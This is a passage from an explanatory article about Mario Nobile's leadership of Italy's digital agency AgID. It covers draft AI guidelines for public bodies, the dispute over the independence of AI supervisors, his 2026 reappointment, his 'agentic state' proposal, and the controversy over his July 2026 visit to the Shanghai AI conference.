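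Separate drafts on buying and developing AI followed in March 2026. The buying guidelines, AgID's *Linee guida per il procurement di Intelligenza Artificiale nella Pubblica Amministrazione* (2026), focus on legal compliance and the effects on an office's organisation. They apply to every component that uses AI, whether the AI is built into a product or only supports its main functions. A municipality that buys accounting software with an AI assistant would therefore have to follow them.

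AgID (2026) sets out general principles for offices that build their own AI systems and links them to the principles for adopting and buying AI and to Law 132/2025. That law allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and the official who makes a decision remains responsible for it.

AgID's guidelines can be binding. Article 71 of the Digital Administration Code lets AgID issue technical rules as guidelines, and the Council of State found in 2017 that such rules bind the bodies they address and that administrative courts can enforce them. As in its other guidelines, AgID distinguishes what an office must do from what it should or may do.

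The guidelines, however, become binding only after AgID completes the whole procedure. It must hold a thirty-day public consultation, hear the administrations concerned and the Garante, and obtain the opinion of the Unified Conference, where central government meets the regions and municipalities. It must then publish the final version.

AgID's wording makes the drafts' status easy to misread. It described the 2025 draft as "adopted" by Determination 17/2025 and the two 2026 drafts as "adopted" by Determination 43/2026, although it was releasing them for comment. The second consultation ran from 12 March to 11 April, according to AgID's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the three sets had completed the procedure by December 2026, in the last weeks of the plan that required them. Offices could already use the drafts as advice, but many had presumably started to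 use AI without binding rules from AgID.

The legal basis may also be changing. Licata (2026) reported in *CAD, approvate le novità su Spid, IT-Wallet e cybersicurezza* that an update of the Digital Administration Code was approved in late November 2026. The changes she highlights concern digital identity, IT-Wallet and cybersecurity, and it is unclear whether they affect the guidelines.

### The dispute over independence

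The Garante wanted a larger role from the start. In March 2024 its president, Pasquale Stanzione, told Parliament and the government that data protection authorities had the expertise and independence to supervise AI. The government chose AgID and ACN instead.

The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, objected to putting a government agency in charge of AI, no matter who is in power. Its group in the lower house, Deputati PD, wanted a single independent authority and warned that the bill divided responsibilities in a way that would cause confusion.

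The government responded in the decree by keeping the two agencies but leaving independent bodies in charge of some sensitive areas. The Garante covers policing, borders and justice, the financial regulators cover their own sectors, and the coordination committee is supposed to coordinate the system. The AI Act gives this arrangement some support. It requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it doesn't generally require them to be separate from the government. It sets a stricter standard for the areas assigned to the Garante.

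The objection is partly valid for AgID. Butti chose Nobile and approves the agency's budget, and AgID has to promote AI while supervising the organisations that certify it. The AI Act limits the second conflict. A notifying authority can't sell certification or consultancy, and the people who assess a laboratory can't also decide whether to approve it. AgID's decisions also concern laboratories, in which a government will seldom have a political interest.

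The objection is stronger against ACN. If a ministry used AI to decide who receives welfare benefits, ACN, an agency under the Prime Minister, would have to investigate the government's own system, and the Garante's powers under the decree would not cover the case. The exceptions also make the opposition's other complaint harder to answer. Letting independent bodies keep some of the work makes the system less dependent on the government, but there are now six authorities, and a citizen with a complaint has to work out which one is responsible.

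## The second term: renewal, public statements and the Shanghai dispute

### The renewal

Butti reappointed Nobile by a decree of 13 January 2026, two months before his first term ended. The new term lasts three years from the end of the first, so it should run until March 2029. The early decision avoided a gap like the one in 2023, when AgID had no head for more than two weeks.

In the decree, Butti justified the renewal by saying that Nobile had received top marks for his performance in both 2023 and 2024 and that the government did not want to interrupt the PNRR projects AgID was carrying out.

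The marks are weaker evidence than they look because they came from the political authority that had chosen Nobile. They mainly show that Butti was satisfied with him, which is already clear from the renewal. They also leave out 2025, when Parliament made AgID a national AI authority.

The PNRR argument is better. The projects were due by 2026, so a new head would have arrived just as the agency had to finish the work and account for the money. This is a reason to keep Nobile through 2026, but it has little bearing on the other two years of the term, when the PNRR money will be gone and AI will take up more of the job.

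### Statements on AI, 2024 to June 2026

Most of Nobile's known remarks on AI are short quotations from interviews and conferences. They show his priorities better than his reasoning.

An early example is Nobile's interview with GovInsider, a publication on government technology, soon after AgID released the Three-Year Plan for 2024 to 2026. In *Plan in place, tangible results next, says Italy’s digital agency head*, Cavanaugh summed up Nobile's position on AI as a search for a "responsible middle ground". The other main topic was how to help public bodies turn the plan into results.

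In December 2024 AgID sent a written submission to a Chamber of Deputies inquiry into simplifying and digitising procedures between citizens and the administration. The submission (AgID, 2024) described the agency's activities, including progress on its PNRR projects, and gave lawmakers an overview of the country's technology to use in future strategies. Because it is the agency's official account, it is weak evidence of Nobile's personal views on AI.

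He went further on regulation on Radar, a Formiche TV programme. The remarks are undated, but he spoke of the AI Act's full application in 2026 as still to come. According to Italpress' *Nobile (AgID) “L’AI Act va accelerato, i mercati non si autoregolano”*, he acknowledged that markets do not regulate themselves and said nobody should let the technology run on without any analysis. But he complained that the EU had conceived the AI Act in 2021 and would need five years to apply it in full, while the technology kept changing. He argued that regulators can't regulate AI unless they can learn about it and work with it quickly.

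He also wanted to change how Europe regulates, and saw room for an approach between a voluntary code of conduct and more binding rules, though he did not explain what it would contain. The headline was a call to speed up the AI Act, but he may have wanted less rigid rules as well as earlier ones. The EU has since slowed the timetable instead, postponing the obligations for high-risk systems to 2027.

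In an interview on 20 June 2026 (Adnkronos, *Nobile*, 2026), Nobile said that a new national AI strategy would come that year and that the priority now was for public bodies and companies to adopt AI. He described 2026 as the year to define the main elements that would lead to this adoption.

This fits AgID's legal duty to promote AI, but an office that followed Nobile's advice in June might have had only the agency's draft guidelines to work from.

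In the same interview, he announced a memorandum of understanding with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, where the two sides planned to sign it. It was meant to strengthen digital cooperation between Italy, the Gulf countries and other partners (*Nobile*, 2026, Newsbiella.it's reprint of the interview). It is unclear whether they have signed it. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to cooperate and creates few firm obligations, so its value would depend on the projects that followed.

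### The "agentic state"

On 26 November 2026 Nobile spoke in Rome at *Digitale, la trasformazione accelera*, an event on AI organised by the news agency Adnkronos. He described an "agentic state" that anticipates what citizens need instead of only answering their requests (Pulcini, 2026, *Nobile (Agid): "Verso uno Stato agentico"*). The name comes from AI agents, programs that can carry out a task in several steps and use other software, whereas a basic chatbot only answers questions.

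Zazoom's *Nobile Agid* (2026), which carries part of the Adnkronos report, quotes Nobile as saying "we are already testing the agents". He defined the agentic state as one that acts before being asked, and said that in practice this means linking services.

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) had already divided government and public administration into ten functional layers and discussed how agents would change them. Ilves, Kilian and colleagues offered the paper as a starting point for discussion and shared experiments, and said it was not a fixed roadmap.

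For an Italian town hall, the change would begin with routine messages to citizens. Usually a citizen makes a request, the office processes it and then communicates the result. *Dal rispondere all'anticipare*, documentation from OpenCity Italia, which supplies software to public bodies, says that offices rarely take the initiative in telling citizens about deadlines, renewals and the progress of a case. Citizens expect these messages, which often arrive late or never.

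Suppose that a resident's disabled parking permit is about to expire. In an agentic version of the service:

1. The municipality's system finds the expiry date in its own records some weeks in advance.
2. An agent checks the population register to see whether the resident still lives there, and asks the responsible health body's system whether the entitlement still holds.
3. It fills in the renewal form and sends it to the resident's registered digital address or an app.
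4. The resident confirms or corrects the details, and an official approves the renewal.

A program that checks a date in a database can handle the first step without AI. Agents become useful in the second and third steps, which involve several systems or documents in different formats. This is presumably why Nobile spoke of linking services. Linking them is also the hard part, because the records belong to different bodies, and AgID can set technical rules for exchanging them but can't clean up everyone's data.

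The fourth step matters legally because Law 132/2025 leaves the decision to an official. An agent could prepare the renewal but could not refuse it by itself.

A state that acts before residents apply can also make mistakes. If the register has an old address, the resident may never see the form. If the health body's entry is wrong, the system may classify her as not entitled and send nothing, and she would have no refusal to appeal against. The ordinary application would therefore have to remain available. The system also reduces privacy, because it must combine records about people who have not requested anything.

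Italy's progress is hard to judge because it is unclear which agents Nobile meant, which offices were testing them and how well they worked. Zazoom listed an interview with him at another event, the Digital Innovation Forum, under a bolder headline that, according to the World Economic Forum, Italy's public services were "already ready for AI agents". That could mean only that the services have suitable technical connections, so his statement that tests were under way is the safer guide to Italy's progress.

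### Skills, and what he has not discussed

At the same Rome event, Nobile called skills the key step. He said that people had been talking about chatbots six months earlier and were now talking about agents. He sees the contest as one between people who can use these technologies and people who can't, rather than between humans and machines, according to Zazoom's *Ai Nobile Agid* (2026).

This is sensible advice for public employees, because somebody has to notice when an agent has misread a file. It is incomplete as a general account of how AI will affect people, since training helps a worker whose job changes but may not help one whose whole task an agent can do. The remark also seems to conflict with the agentic state, which should demand less skill from citizens because the service comes to them. The two ideas are most consistent if he was thinking mainly of officials and companies.

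Nobile seems to have said little in public about the dangers of advanced AI systems or how humans should oversee AI. The Radar remarks come closest, but they concern markets and the pace of regulation. AgID's guidelines deal with risk assessment, but they are official texts with many contributors and do not show whether he personally worries about more powerful systems.

### The trip to Shanghai

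A statement about China caused Nobile more trouble than any other. He attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, held from 17 to 20 July 2026, and posted about its opening on LinkedIn.

WAIC is China's main AI event, and it had unusual political importance in 2026. Xi Jinping gave the opening speech, his first in-person appearance there since the conference began in 2018. *WAIC 2026, Xi Jinping lancia l'alleanza globale per l'IA* (Contu, 2026) reports that he said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a single country's solo performance. The day before, 29 countries had signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai.

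Italy had just moved closer to the United States. Armando Varricchio, the foreign minister's special envoy for new technologies, had signed the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity in Washington. This political declaration accompanies Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to build a shared AI ecosystem among allies, with common standards and supply chains. Italy had not yet joined Pax Silica, but the press expected it to join within weeks, during a visit by Jacob Helberg, the American official behind the initiative.

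According to Decode39's *AI, does Italy stand with China?* (2026), Nobile also told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, "I fully share the position expressed by President Xi Jinping". He described that position as the view that AI should serve the common good, and added that all countries needed to work together on effective governance.

The remark was useful to Beijing because a senior official of a G7 country endorsed Xi by name on Chinese state television's international channel. Few people would object to its mention of the common good. The quotation comes from CGTN, which had every reason to choose his warmest words and may have left out other things he said.

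### The call for resignation

In an editorial headline on 18 July, while the conference was still running, the Italian news site Formiche called for AgID's leadership to resign. Rossi (2026), in *AI, Italia con la Cina?*, accepted that the trip could pass for a normal official visit in isolation, but he objected to its combination with the signature in Washington, which he placed just two weeks earlier. Formiche had reported that signature in June, so the gap was at least seventeen days.

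Rossi argued that the competition over AI is about chips and models, but above all about who writes the rules. Technical standards determine which systems work together, how they are certified and where data can flow, and the power to set them lasts longer than a technological lead. He saw Pax Silica and WAIC as rival attempts to gather countries around different standards, so a country that helps build one can't lend legitimacy to the other. In his view, Italy had lent WAIC legitimacy by sending the head of its digital agency to Shanghai. He thought the visit could put Italy's entry into Pax Silica at risk and cause a deeper rift with Washington than an earlier dispute over Iran and the Sigonella air base in Sicily.

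Decode39, Formiche's English-language sister publication, presented the demand more mildly, as a call for the government to formally distance itself from the visit and assess whether Nobile could continue to lead AgID. It also contrasted the trip with the China policy of Giorgia Meloni's government, which had left the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's global infrastructure programme, and used its "Golden Power" to limit Chinese influence over strategic assets. Decode39 said there was no sign that this policy had changed.

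Rossi is right that standards matter, but AgID has limited freedom to set them because its AI rules must follow the EU AI Act and Law 132/2025. Decode39 did not report that Nobile had signed anything in Shanghai or promised to adopt a Chinese standard. The visit could give a misleading impression of Italian policy, and the CGTN remark probably did, but the visit did not change what an Italian office may buy or how a laboratory certifies an AI system.

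### Two analysts on ambiguity

Formiche followed the editorial with two expert interviews. The first, on 20 July, was with Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank (Zazoom, *Italia AI Perché tra Cina e Usa non c’è spazio per ambiguità*, 2026). Decode39 published the English version as *Italy’s AI strategy in a US-China world*.

Riboua said the room to manoeuvre that governments think they have between the two camps is "an illusion". Her example was the United Arab Emirates, which built much of its telephone network with the Chinese company Huawei. When it tried to buy American F-35 fighter jets years later, the US government made removing Huawei's equipment a condition of the sale, and the Emirates suspended the purchase.

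She saw several risks for an American ally that sends mixed signals. China concentrates on the ministries and companies that seem most receptive, and other members of the alliance find it easier to waver. Engineers and offices also get used to particular systems, which makes it expensive to change course later.

The interviewer had asked her to leave the Italian case aside, so her answers are not a judgement on Nobile. The Emirates' example also concerns an existing network that would have been costly to remove. A conference visit does not create a comparable network, although it might be a first step towards buying one.

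On 21 July, Rossi (2026) published the second interview, *L'ambiguità sull'intelligenza artificiale ha un costo strategico*, with Beniamino Irdi, head of the consultancy HighGround and a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund. Irdi thinks China is trying less to build the best AI than to become everyone's default supplier through cheap and open models, and then to turn their wide use into political influence. In his view, if a government gives no clear direction, its companies, universities and local offices will choose the cheapest option. The country could then lose its allies' trust and become dependent on Chinese technology without having decided to.

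In Decode39's *In the AI race, ambiguity is not neutral*, Irdi said that countries still have considerable room to deal with both sides on individual tools, commerce and research, but very little on standards, governance and public administration. The editorial does not make this distinction, which counts against Nobile because his agency works in those last three areas.

But Irdi's conclusion also undermines Rossi's premise in the editorial that there is no third way between Washington and Beijing. Citing uncertainty about recent signals from Washington, Irdi said that Europe should develop its own AI ecosystem faster, and that this increasingly looked like the only way out of the dilemma. He admitted that it would be difficult and Europe was already very late. If he is right, full alignment with the United States is not a complete answer either.

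### The case for attending, and the silence

Nobody appears to have defended the trip outright. Carlo Alberto Giusti, the rector of Link University in Rome, came closest in Decode39's *Rector Giusti*. He declined to enter the controversy and pointed out that there is a level of government above AgID. He thought authority lay in Varricchio's signature in Washington rather than Nobile's presence in Shanghai. But he also called Pax Silica essential and thought governments should regard Chinese management of a vast AI system as a risk.

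His point is a good answer to the claim that Italy had contradicted itself, because an agency head can't change the country's alliances by going to a conference. Chinese companies also sell AI in Europe and China is trying to shape international rules, so an official who writes guidelines for public bodies benefits from going and learning what both are planning. But Nobile didn't need to endorse Xi's position on camera, and doing so was a mistake for an official whose government had just signed the American declaration.

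Whether the trip was a reason for Nobile to resign depends on who approved it, which remains unknown. If Butti's office did, the contradiction was the government's, and removing Nobile would not have resolved it. If Nobile went without political approval, the criticism falls mostly on him. Decode39 asked both AgID and Butti for an interview or a statement, but neither had replied when it published *Italy with China on AI?* a few days after the first reports. In its interview with Giusti, Decode39 nevertheless suggested to him that the visit now clearly looked like an individual mistake, without citing any official who had said so.

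Nobile, Butti and the foreign ministry were silent in July, and it is unclear whether any of them gave an explanation later. Their silence left two sister publications, Formiche and Decode39, to frame the dispute. These ran the editorial, the follow-up reports and the interviews with all three experts, so it is difficult to judge how much the visit troubled anyone in the Italian government or in Washington.

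Nobile was still AgID's Director General when he spoke about the agentic state on 26 November, four months after the editorial.
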